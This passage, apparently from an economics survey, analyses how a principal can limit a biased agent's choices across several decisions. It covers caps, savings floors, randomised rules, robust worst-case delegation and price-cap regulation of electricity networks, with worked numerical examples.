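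The main theorem also assumes that both sides' payoffs curve in the same way as the action changes. The principal's bias can vary with the state, but in each decision, missing one's ideal action by a given amount must lower either side's payoff equally. We can then work out the principal's payoff from the agent's payoff, U. With squared losses, for example, U determines the average and total variance of any lottery, which are all the principal cares about. If she cares less than the agent about misses in some decisions, she also cares which decision the lottery affects. Kleiner has a version of the test for such cases, where the best rule can include lotteries.

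Finally, the test requires that nothing except the permitted set limits the actions. The proof that every convex function below h belongs to a rule uses actions and lotteries of any size. As with fixed totals, the best rule may therefore call for actions that are impossible in practice, such as negative spending. A principal who faces other limits on actions can still describe rules by the agent's payoff U, but U must satisfy further constraints, so a set that fails the test may still be the best one available.

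## Restricting or randomising decisions on which both sides agree

A principal may gain indirectly from restricting a decision on which she and the agent agree, because the restriction can change what the agent gets out of another decision. For example, the owner of a company and its manager may agree on how to split promotion spending among products, while the manager wants to spend more on promotion overall and less on research than the owner does. If the owner caps promotion spending on each product, extra promotion money becomes less useful to the manager, and he leaves more for research.

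When the states were normally distributed, restricting or randomising the decisions on which both sides agreed hurt the principal as much as the agent and gained her nothing. This result can change if all the decisions draw on one fixed resource, or if she minds a bad outcome in the agreed decision less than the agent does.

### Dividing a fixed income

Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, studies a person who plans to save but is tempted to spend. The principal is her long-run self, who makes the plan, and the agent is her short-run self, who does the spending. An income of 1 has to cover two goods, c₁ and c₂, and savings, s. The payoffs are

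principal: θ[u₁(c₁; r₁) + u₂(c₂; r₂)] + v(s)

agent: θ[u₁(c₁; r₁) + u₂(c₂; r₂)] + b·v(s).

Only the agent sees the state, which consists of the general urgency of spending, θ, and the taste for each good, r₁ and r₂. The number b is between 0 and 1, and a lower b means a stronger bias against saving. For any amount saved, both selves would divide the rest between the goods in the same way.

The principal may set a floor on savings and a cap on each good. An earlier version, *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti, 2015), also allows a cap on savings and floors on the goods, and shows that neither helps her.

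In Galperti's example, Ann shops for clothes with her friend Becky and tries new restaurants with her friend Cindy. Some weeks she sees one of them, and some weeks both. To put numbers on this, suppose the payoff from each use of money is a weight times the logarithm of the amount. Clothes have weight 3 if Becky is there and 1 if not, and restaurants have weight 3 if Cindy is there and 1 if not. Savings have weight 1 for the long-run self and 0.8 for the short-run self. Each self then wants to divide the income in proportion to the weights:

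| Week | Long-run self: clothes, restaurants, savings | Short-run self: clothes, restaurants, savings |
|---|---|---|
| Becky only | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.625, 0.208, 0.167 |
| Cindy only | 0.200, 0.600, 0.200 | 0.208, 0.625, 0.167 |
| Both | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 | 0.441, 0.441, 0.118 |

A savings floor of 0.2 would give the long-run self exactly what she wants in weeks with one friend, but it would make her save too much in weeks with both. A floor of 0.143 is right for weeks with both friends but has no effect in weeks with one. She can keep the lower floor and add a cap of 0.6 on each good. In a week with Becky, the short-run self then spends 0.025 less on clothes and puts 0.014 of that into restaurants and 0.011 into savings. This removes about a third of the long-run self's loss in that week, and the caps have no effect when both friends come.

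With these numbers, the floor and two caps are her best combination if the probability of seeing both friends is above about 0.17. If it is lower, she does better with a single floor between about 0.19 and 0.2.

### Why a cap on an uncontested good raises savings

Before the cap, the short-run self divides his money so that the last unit spent on clothes, spent on restaurants or saved is worth the same to him. In a week with Becky, that value is 4.8. The long-run self also values the last unit of clothes and restaurants at 4.8, but she values the last unit of savings at 6. She therefore loses almost nothing from a small forced move from clothes to restaurants, while a small move from clothes to savings gains her 1.2 per unit moved. In general, her gain from moving money to savings is (1 − b)v′(s) per unit.

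The loss grows with the square of the distortion, so a tight cap can do more harm than good. But Galperti proves that if payoffs add up across goods, a slight cap is always better than full discretion, even if it applies to only one good. If they don't, most of the freed money might go to the uncapped good, so he assumes that savings are a substitute for the capped good.

The cap works because money left for spending can no longer go where it is most useful. The short-run self gives up less by saving, so he saves more.

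### How strong a bias such caps can correct

Galperti proves that every optimal plan of this kind includes caps on particular goods when the bias is weak enough. When the bias is strong enough, every optimal plan has only a savings floor. In between, whether optimal plans include caps depends on how likely the different states are.

Ann's case with b equal to 0.2 illustrates why the second result holds. Her short-run self would save only 0.048 in a week with Becky, so even a floor of 0.143 binds every week. Once savings are at the floor, a cap on clothes moves money to restaurants and none to savings, so it worsens the mix of goods without any benefit. If Ann sees each friend half the time, her best plan is a floor of 1/6, which fixes her savings in every week.

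People with weaker biases need more rules here. A weak bias calls for a low floor, because a high one would interfere too much when spending is worthwhile. The low floor still allows some overspending in weeks when one good is especially attractive, and a cap on that good can reduce it.

This requires uncertainty about tastes. If the principal knew r₁ and r₂ and was unsure only about θ, a savings floor alone would be optimal under mild conditions. A cap that forces a bad mix of goods would then have the same effect as making the agent throw money away, which Amador, Werning and Angeletos showed in 2006 is rarely worthwhile. A narrower range of tastes also makes it easier to show that a given bias is too strong for caps to help.

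Some optimal plans have caps but no floor. Suppose that seeing both friends makes Ann want to spend much more on each activity than seeing only one does. The caps chosen for other weeks then also bind in weeks when she sees both. Together they limit her total spending, so a binding floor would only make her save too much.

Galperti compares these results with surveys of household budgeting. Chip Heath and Jack Soll found that people set budgets for harmless purchases such as sports tickets and blue jeans, which is hard to explain if budgets exist only to control temptation by particular goods. In another survey, Gerrit Antonides and colleagues found that people with a short-term outlook were less likely to use budgets. Both findings fit the theory, but the second may instead arise because impatient people are worse at keeping to a budget or at seeing that they need one. The survey did not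 measure how tight the budgets were, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What caps and floors leave out

Galperti considers only permitted sets that are boxes, cut off by the limit on total income. Kleiner's test does not apply here because income, as well as the permitted set, limits the actions. Galperti explains that the standard methods for finding the best rule do not work in this problem, and that simple limits are easier to monitor and common in practice.

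A rule that links the savings floor to spending on each good can do better. Suppose Ann must save 0.2 of her income, but only 1/7 if she spends no more than 3/7 on either good. With b = 0.8, her short-run self then chooses exactly what her long-run self wants in all three kinds of week. With Becky, the short-run self could qualify for the lower floor only by buying far fewer clothes than he wants. The rule works perfectly only because there are three possible states, but it shows that the best caps and floor can fall short of the best permitted set. Galperti's results therefore show when to add caps to a floor, but leave open whether the principal should use some other shape.

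### Paying with risk

When the decisions do not share a resource, restricting an agreed decision frees nothing for the others. The principal can still discourage high requests in a biased decision by making the outcome of the agreed decision random.

Suppose there is one biased decision, with state x and bias β, and one aligned decision, with state z, where both sides want the action z. The agent weights the two decisions equally. The principal gives the aligned decision a weight κ between 0 and 1, so she loses less than he does when the action there differs from z. Kleiner measures losses as half the squared distance between the action taken and the action wanted. A lottery over the aligned action with average z and variance σ² therefore gives the agent an expected loss of σ²/2 and the principal one of κσ²/2. If κ is 0.1, she can impose ten units of loss on him for every unit she bears.

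Kleiner proves that if κ is small enough, every optimal rule uses lotteries in some states that occur with positive probability. This holds for any number of biased and aligned decisions, even if the states are correlated. The principal can put all the risk into one aligned decision, because the agent cares only about the total variance across decisions. More generally, she should put the risk where she minds it least.

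For x uniform on [0,1], Kleiner's proof gives a simple lottery that works for any β. The agent reports both states. The principal takes x − β, her own ideal, in the biased decision, and tosses a coin to choose between z + √(2βx) and z − √(2βx) in the aligned one. The variance is 2βx, so a higher report of x brings more risk. If the agent reports x′ instead of x and is honest about z, his loss in Kleiner's units is

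(x′ − β − x)²/2 + βx′ = (x′ − x)²/2 + βx + β²/2,

which is smallest when x′ = x. He has no reason to exaggerate, because the extra risk exactly cancels what he would gain from a higher action.

In the units of the running example, without the factor of one half, the principal's loss under this lottery is κβ. It becomes negligible as κ falls, whereas her loss from the best cap on the biased decision stays the same. But the simple lottery removes the whole bias at the price of a lot of risk. If x and z are independent, we can solve Kleiner's problem for the best compromise. At β = 1/4, the losses are:

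| Weight κ on the aligned decision | Best cap, aligned decision left free | Simple lottery | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |

For κ between β and 1/2, the best rule gives the agent full discretion in the biased decision up to 1 − β/κ. Above that, his action rises by only (1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ) for each unit of x, and the variance increases. At κ = 1/2, the rule becomes the ordinary cap of 1 − 2β with no lottery, and this cap remains optimal for higher κ. So in this example, risk is worth using whenever the principal cares less than half as much as the agent about the aligned decision.

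When κ and β are both 1/4, the biased action is two-thirds of x, and the aligned action is about 0.47x above or below z, depending on the coin. If x is 0.9, the biased action is 0.6, close to the 0.65 the principal wants, and the aligned action is about 0.42 above or below z.

### Why a fixed distortion does not work

The principal cannot replace the coin with a shift of the aligned action in a fixed direction, because the agent can cancel the shift by misreporting z. If he reported honestly, a shift of the same size would hurt both sides as much as the lottery does. But suppose x is 0.9, z is 0.5 and the rule adds 0.42 to whatever z he reports. He reports 0.08 and gets 0.5, exactly what he wants. The shift does him no harm, so it does not discourage him from exaggerating x.

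He cannot avoid a lottery this way. Its average already equals his ideal, so any other report of z makes him worse off, and no report removes the variance.

A principal who uses a fixed distortion must also deter lies about z. Under any rule without lotteries, the actions are the slopes of the agent's payoff U. If U is smooth, the rate at which the aligned action changes with x must equal the rate at which the biased action changes with z. A distortion that grows with x therefore forces the biased action to depend on z, even though z does not affect what either side wants from that action. Kleiner shows that as κ approaches zero, the ratio of the loss to κ grows without bound under the best rule without lotteries, while the loss under the simple lottery stays proportional to κ.

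A fixed spread between two actions can discourage an agent from lying when both actions depend on one hidden fact, because the agent then has no other fact to misreport.

### A budget that shrinks as the policy moves

A fixed distortion can also work when what the agent wants from the second decision is known. Antić and Iaryczower (2020), in *Beyond Delegation*, study a legislature that controls both an agency's policy and the budget for implementing it. The agency knows which policy suits the circumstances but is biased in one direction. It always wants more money, whereas the legislature has an ideal budget. Each cares more about the budget when the policy is close to what it wants.

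One example is a bailout during a financial crisis. The US Treasury knows better than Congress whether rescuing large or small firms would be more effective, but it favours large ones. Under the best rule that leads the Treasury to choose differently in the two cases, the budget falls as the share for large firms rises, so the Treasury has to accept a smaller budget to give large firms a larger share.

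When small firms most need help, the bailout is larger than Congress would choose if it knew the state. In intermediate states, the allocation lies between what the two sides want, but the total is less than either wants. When large firms most need help, both the total and the share going to large firms are lower than either side wants. The two sides do not agree about the budget in general, but in the last two cases they agree that it is too small.

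The pattern also appears in a simplified version with two equally likely states. Congress wants policy 0 in one state and 1 in the other, with a budget of 1 in both, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these targets. In each state, the Treasury wants a policy 1.25 higher than Congress does, and its payoff is the budget minus the squared deviation from its preferred policy. The best deterministic rule offers a choice between policy 0.41 with a budget of 1.24 and policy 0.77 with a budget of 0.76. Congress's average loss is then 0.167, compared with 0.25 if it fixed the policy at 0.5 and the budget at 1.

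With two states and the same ideal budget in both, Congress needs no distortion if the bias is at most 1/2. In state 0, the Treasury's ideal is then at least as close to 0 as to 1, so it has no reason to lie. As the bias rises above 1/2, the policy responds less and less to the state. In Antić and Iaryczower's full model, the range of budgets first widens and then narrows as the bias grows, because information about the policy is no longer worth big changes in the budget when the conflict is very large.

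### Waste, commitment and acceptance

Under each of these rules, a principal who knew the state could make the agent better off without making herself worse off. A cap on an uncontested good binds exactly when that good is most valuable. This matters more for public services than for Ann's clothes. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, applies the model to a government that spends too much overall but has no favourites among services. Society may then want to cap a service such as national security, and the cap would bind when a threat makes more security worthwhile. In the model, the cap is still justified because society gains more from lower public spending in those states than it loses from the distortion. Anyone writing such a cap into a constitution would need very reliable estimates to justify it.

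Lotteries can be much more wasteful. At κ = β = 1/4, the best lottery lowers the principal's average loss from 0.042 under the best cap to 0.035, but raises the agent's from 0.042 to 0.111, so he loses about ten times as much as she gains. An agent who could refuse the job might do so. Kleiner's calculation also includes only the principal's and agent's losses. If the aligned decision is which patients a clinic sees first, the patients bear the risk too, and κ should include the harm to them, which may be large even if the decision matters little to the principal.

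It is also hard to commit to a lottery. Once the agent has reported z, both sides know the best aligned action and would rather take it than hold the lottery. If the agent expects the principal to give in, the risk no longer deters him from exaggerating. Under the rule that sets the biased action at two-thirds of the report, he would report one and a half times the true x, up to the maximum of 1. He would then effectively face a cap of 2/3, and the principal would lose 0.047, more than under the best ordinary cap. A principal who cannot bind herself to a lottery should therefore not announce one. She also has to show that the lottery is fair, since one she could influence would look like punishment or favouritism.

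The principal must also commit to a cap or a budget schedule. For example, once the Treasury has made the case for helping large firms, Congress would like to add money to the bailout. Galperti assumes that people keep to their plans, and mentions possible reasons such as the wish to be consistent and the fear that one lapse will lead to others. But a cap or schedule is definite and known beforehand, so anyone can check whether the principal has applied it, while with a lottery they must check the draw as well as the outcome.

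The principal must also be able to observe what she restricts. Galperti notes that a university can easily require a minimum number of teaching hours, but may be unable to limit the time a professor spends on each research project. It can then set only the teaching minimum, even if limits on research time would also help.

These difficulties are probably why such lotteries are mainly of theoretical interest. Kleiner acknowledges that in practice we may care mostly about rules without lotteries, and Antić and Iaryczower exclude them as unrealistic for the control of public agencies. A fixed cap or a published budget schedule is easier to defend to the people it affects, though they may still object to a limit on something nobody thinks is excessive.

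## When separate limits or a convex set give the best guarantee

A sum cap lets the agent trade one decision against another, so its value depends on how often he has something to trade. A principal who enters a new market or regulates a new industry may have no idea how often that happens. McGovern and colleagues study a principal who knows what both sides want in every state, but not how likely each state is or how the states of different decisions are correlated. The principal compares rules by their guarantee, which is her expected loss under the worst distribution of states for that rule. When the decisions are alike, linking them cannot improve the guarantee.

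### Average and worst-case losses

For any given rule, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the state in which the principal loses most. In the running example, we can find that state from how far the rule pushes the agent below his ideal. If he ends up e below it in one decision, the principal's loss there is

(β − e)² = β² − e(2β − e).

Restraining him helps her as long as e is below 2β and hurts her beyond that.

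At β = 1/4, the threshold is 0.5. Separate caps of 0.5 never push the agent more than 0.5 below his ideal action, because that action is never above 1. The principal therefore never loses more than 0.125, her loss under full discretion. The best sum cap, about 0.653, pushes him further when both states are high. In state (1, 1), he takes about 0.327 in each decision, while she wants 0.75. She loses 0.359, compared with 0.125 under separate caps.

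| Rule at β = 1/4 | Average loss, independent uniform states | Average loss, uniform states that are always equal | Loss in the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fixed total of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Sum cap of 0.653 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.359 |
| Separate caps of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Sum cap of 1 with separate caps of 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

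When the two components of the state are independent, the sum cap of 0.653 does worse than full discretion in only 6% of states, so these states hardly affect its average loss. But both components are high in all of them, and a common cause can make such states frequent. If the components are equal with probability p and independent otherwise, separate caps have a lower average loss than the sum cap once p is above about 0.51.

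Without lotteries, no permitted set can guarantee a loss below 0.125 at this bias, whether or not it links the decisions. If the set contains a pair of actions that are both between 0 and 1, that pair is the agent's ideal in some state. He takes it in that state, and the principal loses 0.125. If the set contains no such pair, then in the state (0.75, 0.75), where the principal wants (0.5, 0.5), every permitted pair is at least 0.5 away from what she wants, so she loses at least 0.25.

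Separate caps of 0.5 therefore give the best guarantee of any permitted set, but other sets match it. The last rule in the table, for example, links the decisions but never pushes the agent more than 0.5 below his ideal in either, and its average loss is slightly lower than that of separate caps when the states are independent. A principal who cares about the worst case can still link decisions if she keeps the joint limit loose enough.

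### The best rule for one decision

Lotteries can improve the guarantee. For a single decision, McGovern and colleagues find a best rule with up to three regions. When the agent wants more than the principal does, the regions are, from low states to high ones:

- accommodation, where the agent gets his ideal action,
- calibrated randomisation, where each state leads to its own lottery,
- pooling, where all states lead to the same lottery.

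Accommodation occurs only if the bias grows with the state and is small enough in low states. With a constant bias of 1/4, the agent gets a different lottery for each state from 0 to 0.75 and the same lottery for all higher states.

With squared losses, the principal and the agent care only about the average and the variance of a lottery. Let d be the amount by which the average action exceeds the principal's ideal, so the average is β − d below the agent's ideal. The rule raises the average action as the state rises. On its own, this would tempt agents in lower states to exaggerate, so the variance must also rise, by 2(β − d) for each unit increase in the average. The principal's loss is d² plus the variance. To keep this loss the same in every state, the average must rise by d/β for each unit increase in the state. The average therefore rises more slowly than the state and gets closer to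 the principal's ideal as the variance grows.

Pooling starts at state 0.75 because an agent in that state and the principal in state 1 both want the action 0.75 and rank all lotteries the same way. The agent in state 0.75 must not want to report state 1, so in state 1 the principal cannot prefer the lottery for that state to the one for state 0.75. She therefore gains nothing by offering separate lotteries. The pooled lottery has an average of 0.625, halfway between the actions she wants in states 0.75 and 1.

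| State | Principal's ideal action | Average action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.006 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.454 | 0.133 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.209 |

The principal's loss is the same in every state up to 0.75, and again in state 1. It equals

β²(1 − ½e^(−(1 − β)/β))²,

which is about 0.0594 at β = 1/4, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion. The improvement is about 5%. At β = 0.10 it is negligible, but at β = 1/2 the guarantee falls from 0.25 to 0.166. The agent's knowledge becomes useless for the guarantee only when the bias reaches 1, the full range of states.

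McGovern and colleagues show that no rule does better by constructing a distribution of states under which even the best rule loses this much. At β = 1/4, this distribution puts a probability of 2.5% on state 0 and 4.9% on state 1, and spreads the rest between 0 and 0.75 with a density that falls as the state rises. Every cap in that range meets the condition for the best cap on one decision, so the principal has no reason to prefer one to another. She could do as well under this distribution by ignoring the agent and fixing the action at −0.006.

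The best rule is less intuitive when the agent responds too little to the state. The agent and the principal then want the same action in some state, but the agent wants less than the principal on one side of that state and more on the other. The best rule can use a lottery even in the state where they agree. If it guaranteed the action they both want, the agent would also choose that action in more extreme states, where the principal wants an action further away.

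A rule that randomises after the agent has reported is hard to commit to. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a simpler form of randomisation, in which a principal who knows the average state but not the distribution draws a cap at random and tells the agent what it is before he chooses. With a constant bias and squared losses, this is better than any fixed cap because no single distribution is the worst for all fixed caps. When the average state is below the bias, the best rule needs an additional lottery. Even when the principal knows nothing about the distribution, a suitable random cap guarantees a loss of at most 0.0609 at β = 1/4, achieving about half of the possible improvement on full discretion.

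### Why linking cannot improve the guarantee

Suppose the principal delegates several identical decisions and applies the best rule for a single decision to each of them. Her loss in each decision is at most 0.0594, however the states are distributed or correlated. With two decisions, her total loss is at most 0.119.

McGovern and colleagues then show that no joint rule has a better guarantee. They take the worst distribution for one decision and give every decision the same state, so the agent never has a high state in one decision to set against a low state in another.

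The proof turns any joint rule into a rule for one decision. Suppose the joint rule leads to the actions 0.4 and 0.6 when both states are 0.5. The new rule picks one of the two decisions at random and uses its action, so a report of 0.5 leads to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The agent's expected loss from any report is then half of his total loss under the joint rule, so if he had no reason to lie under that rule, he still has none. The principal's expected loss is also half of her total loss. Since no rule for one decision can bring her expected loss below 0.0594 against this distribution, no joint rule can bring the total below 0.119.

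This step needs lotteries because two different actions in the joint rule become a lottery in the new one. The theorem compares joint rules with separate rules that may randomise, so it does not show that a plain box has the best guarantee. Caps of 0.5 guarantee a loss of at most 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.119 guaranteed by the separate lotteries. But in the running example the lotteries lose 0.114 on average, while the caps lose 0.083. Unless the principal cares almost only about the worst case, she should prefer the caps.

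The decisions must also be similar enough for one distribution to make them all difficult. They can differ in scale, so a decision with three times the range of another may also have three times the bias. Their biases can also run in opposite directions. If the agent wants too much in the first decision and too little in the second, the worst distribution pairs high states in the first with low states in the second.

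Constant biases of 0.1 and 0.3 on the same scale do not meet the condition, and McGovern and colleagues note that linking might then improve the guarantee. When two decisions depended on one state with a known uniform distribution, a principal with unequal biases could gain by regulating the difference between the actions. Linking can therefore help even when the states move together, though this result does not show what she can guarantee when the distribution is unknown.

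### Known distributions and unknown correlation

Often the principal has records for each decision but has rarely seen the decisions made together, so she knows how each state is distributed but not how the states are correlated. In *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, Carroll (2017) studies a seller in this position who is selling several goods to a buyer. He proves that pricing each good separately gives the best guaranteed profit.

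In an example that Carroll takes from Hart and Nisan, a buyer values each of two goods at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the seller offers the goods separately at a price of 1 each, she earns 2 whether the two values are independent or always equal. If she sells them only as a pair, at a price of 3, she earns 2.25 on average when the values are independent, because three buyers out of four will pay it, but only 1.5 when the values are always equal, because only half will.

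This sensitivity does not prove Carroll's theorem, since some way of combining the goods might beat separate prices under every correlation. If the goods differ, combining them can beat separate prices even when their values move together. Suppose the first good is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The best separate prices earn 3. If high values always go together, the seller can charge 1 for the first good, 3 for the second and 5 for both, and earn 3.33. Carroll therefore has to construct a less regular joint distribution under which no pricing scheme earns more than 3. His theorem covers goods that differ in any way, but it relies on payments.

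In the running example, the same conclusion holds without payments. Suppose the principal knows that each state is uniform but not how the states are correlated. Under separate caps of 0.5, she loses 0.083 on average whatever the correlation. If the states are always equal, any joint rule again corresponds to a rule for one decision, possibly with lotteries. Kleiner showed that lotteries do not help with a uniform state, so no joint rule loses less than 0.083 when the states are always equal.

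Separate caps therefore have the best guarantee here, and the principal needs no lotteries. This argument for a plain box is stronger than the one for a principal who knows nothing about the distribution. It also distinguishes the box from the rule that combines a sum cap of 1 with separate caps of 0.625, which had the same worst state. That rule loses 0.090 on average if one state is high exactly when the other is low.

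### When the agent's second choices are unknown

A principal may know what the agent would do if unrestricted, but not how he will react to a limit. For example, she may know a manager's ideal plan but not which part of it he would give up first. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) finds that for many kinds of uncertainty about the agent's preferences, the best permitted set is convex, meaning that if it contains two combinations of actions, it also contains every mixture of them.

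Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) explain the argument in slides for a talk on the paper. The principal has a belief about how likely each state is and knows the agent's ideal combination in each one. She also knows that moving in a straight line towards his ideal always makes him better off. He will therefore never choose a permitted combination if another permitted one lies on the line between it and his ideal. But he might choose almost any of the other permitted combinations, depending on his preferences.

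In a single decision with β = 1/4 and state 0.45, the principal wants 0.2 and the agent wants 0.45. If the permitted set has a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent with squared losses would take 0.4, the nearer action, and the principal would lose 0.04. An agent who hates to fall short might take 0.6, and she would lose 0.16. If she fills the gap, the agent takes 0.45 and she loses 0.0625. The gap would help her in this state if she knew that the agent would move down, but it worsens her guarantee.

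With several decisions, if adding all mixtures of the permitted combinations makes the agent's ideal combination available, he takes it. Otherwise, every combination he might now choose is a mixture of combinations he might have chosen before. The principal never likes a mixture less than the worst of its parts, so her worst case cannot get worse. With a single decision, a convex set is an interval, so interval limits are always worst-case optimal under this kind of uncertainty. McGovern and colleagues add that the result for convex sets still holds if the principal doesn't know the distribution of states.

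A sum cap is convex, but it leaves the agent a choice that the principal cannot predict. Under the cap of 0.653, the principal lost only 0.001 in state (0.9, 0.3) because the agent reduced both actions equally. If the agent insists on 0.3 in the second decision, he must cut the first to 0.353, and the principal loses 0.151. A fixed total is even riskier, because an agent whose ideal total is different might choose any division. Alonso and colleagues show that a rule of this kind is worse for the principal than no delegation. Frankel's fixed total avoids this problem only because he assumes a much narrower range of preferences.

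Separate caps do better here if the agent judges each decision on its own. In state (0.9, 0.3), with caps of 0.5, he chooses 0.5 and 0.3 no matter how much he cares about one decision relative to the other. But if the decisions interact in his preferences, he may respond to a cap on the first by changing the second. He might choose 0.5 in both, and the principal would lose 0.225 instead of 0.085.

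Alonso and colleagues allow for such interactions, so their result does not favour boxes. For two decisions, they show that the best set has no straight edges if the agent's possible ideals fill a region without straight edges, such as a disc, and the principal's payoff is strictly concave. This rules out both the sum cap and the box. The result does not apply to the running example, where the ideals fill a square. The best set may also not be convex if the possible ideals do not form a convex set. They give the example of an agent who shares the principal's preferences. She loses nothing by permitting only his possible ideals and excluding the gaps between them.

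Uncertainty about his reactions may lead the principal to drop limits altogether. Suppose that the agent's ideal pair lies in a disc of radius 1, equally likely in every direction from the centre, and that the principal wants a fraction q of the change he wants. She considers a smaller disc of radius r as the permitted set. If his ideal is at a distance t from the centre and outside that disc, his worst choice for her is a point where a straight line from his ideal just touches the disc. Her squared loss is then

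q²t² + (1 − 2q)r².

If q is above 1/2, a larger disc always reduces this loss, so full discretion is best. If q is below 1/2, she should permit only the centre.

At q = 2/3, the best disc for an agent with squared losses and uniform states had a radius of about 0.525. When his ideal is at distance 1, he moves straight to the edge of this disc, and the principal loses 0.020. An agent with other preferences could move sideways, and she would then lose 0.353, but under full discretion she loses only 0.111. So she does better to permit even actions more than 2/3 from the centre, which she never wants. The slides describe the two sides as agreeing on direction but not distance, but a limit on distance can change the direction the agent chooses.

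Agreement on some decisions can also strengthen the case for full discretion. Limiting a contested decision may lead the agent to change the others, so the limit can do more harm when there are more agreed decisions. For squared losses and uniform states, a condition from Alonso and colleagues implies that full discretion is best once agreed decisions outnumber contested ones by more than 12 to 1. In Galperti's model, however, limits on uncontested goods helped the planner because she knew exactly how the spender would react.

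### Which kind of ignorance favours linking

Linking decisions protects the principal when she is unsure about something that affects them all in the same way, such as the size of a common bias. It hurts her when she is unsure how the decisions relate to each other. She needs to know the correlation between states to predict how often the agent will have something to trade, and how he compares the decisions to predict which trades he will make.

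Deb and Roesler, in *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, study a seller who does not know what the buyer has learned about the goods. They find that she gets the best guarantee by selling all the goods as a single bundle. This is the opposite of Carroll's conclusion, so caution alone does not favour separate limits.

A principal may know neither the agent's bias nor the distribution of states. Suppose that her ideal action in each of two decisions can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the agent's bias is the same in both but may be 1 or more. The results of McGovern and colleagues imply that no rule can then guarantee a loss below 0.5. Fixing both actions at 1/2 guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, and so does requiring the actions to add up to 1. But the fixed total never gives her a larger loss than fixing both actions, whatever the state. If she wants (1, 0), for example, the agent will choose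 it under the fixed total, while fixing both actions would give her a loss of 0.5. She should therefore use the fixed total, provided she is confident that the agent's bias is the same in both decisions.

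## Joint limits in price regulation, trade, procurement and manufacturing

Governments used joint limits before economists had worked out which ones were best. Price regulators have capped the average of a firm's prices since the 1980s, and in 1993 trade negotiators agreed to an average cut in farm tariffs. Both rules resemble a sum cap, because the agent can get more of what he wants on one item by accepting less on another. Their success depended largely on the weights, which are harder to choose in practice than in the running example.

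### A cap on a firm's average price

The company that owns a region's electricity network has no competitors, so a regulator limits its prices. The company knows more than the regulator about how customers respond to the price of each service, so the regulator can cap the average price and let the company set the individual ones. *Stage 1 Framework and Approach* (2013), a decision by the Australian Energy Regulator about the networks of New South Wales, describes such a rule and explains why the regulator gave it up.

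Under this rule, the weighted average of the company's prices may rise each year by no more than inflation minus a percentage set in advance:

Σ(new price × quantity) ≤ (1 + allowed increase) × Σ(old price × quantity).

The weights are the quantities sold, so a company that slightly raises the price of a popular service must make a large cut in the price of a rarely used one. Regulators generally use quantities from an earlier year, because the company sets its prices before anyone knows how much it will sell that year.

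In a sum cap, the weight on each action should reflect how strongly the two sides disagree about it. For prices, the quantity sold measures this fairly well. If customers buy 100 units of a service, a price rise of 0.01 costs them about 1 and brings the company about 1.

The regulator hopes the company will lower the price of a service whose customers are sensitive to price and raise the price of one whose customers are not. The company gains from this because the lower price attracts extra sales and the higher one loses few. The change also makes better use of the network, because customers buy more of a service that is worth more to them than it costs to provide.

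Companies have made less use of this freedom than regulators hoped. Giulietti and Waddams Price (2005), in *Incentive Regulation and Efficient Pricing*, reviewed the relative prices that British utilities charged under such caps and found "surprisingly little response" to the incentive. They suggest that the companies put strategic behaviour ahead of short-term profit, even after competitors had entered the market or threatened to.

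The AER found no general improvement in the efficiency of prices in New South Wales and Victoria either. It points out that a network company may lack the meters or the knowledge of demand needed to set efficient prices. Even if it does set them, retailers may not pass them on in full, and many customers learn of a change only when the bill arrives.

### When the company can predict the weights

The company can also profit if the regulator weights prices by an earlier year's sales. Suppose that last year it sold 100 units of each of two services at a price of 1, and that the regulator allows no increase in the average price. The company expects sales of the first service to grow to 120 and sales of the second to fall to 80, whatever it charges. If it leaves both prices at 1, it earns 200. If it raises the first to 1.10 and lowers the second to 0.90, the average under last year's weights is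 still 1, but it earns 204, and customers pay 4 more for the same quantities.

The AER expects companies to behave like this when customers hardly respond to price changes. It also found that companies could earn well above the forecast when sales were higher than expected, and still come close to it when sales were lower. The companies replied that the chance to earn more encouraged them to be efficient. The AER was willing in principle to let them keep a small gain in return for better prices, but concluded that customers had paid more without getting better prices.

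A company can also influence its future weights, because this year's sales help determine them. If raising a price from 1 to 1.10 reduces sales from 100 to 90, a second rise of 0.10 may use only 9 of the allowance instead of 10. Foreman (1995), in *Pricing incentives under price-cap regulation*, shows that under some demand conditions companies can manipulate the most common weighting scheme over time in ways that harm society. The plans for AT&T and British Telecom both capped a weighted average of prices.

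In the running example, the weights were the agent's biases, which were fixed and known to the principal. Here the weights are quantities, which the company can predict better than the regulator and can partly control.

The AER switched to a revenue cap, which limits the company's total revenue. This is also a limit on a weighted sum of prices, but the weights are the year's actual sales. Nobody knows these in advance, so the regulator deducts any excess from a later year's allowance. If the permitted revenue in the example is 200, the company has to give back the extra 4, so it gains nothing by raising the price of the growing service.

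The revenue cap also has drawbacks. Prices may be less stable, because the company has to adjust them when sales differ from the forecast. The AER also accepts that a revenue cap gives companies little incentive to set efficient prices, and wanted separate pricing rules to address this. It still uses revenue caps, most recently in *Control mechanisms* (2026), its decision for Victoria's electricity distributors.

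### Limits on single prices within the average

A cap on the average price also makes price cuts cheaper for the company. Normally, a cut of 0.10 on a service with sales of 100 units costs it 10 on those sales. Under the cap, the same cut lets it charge 0.10 more for another service with the same weight. If that service's customers cannot switch to another supplier, the company earns the 10 back.

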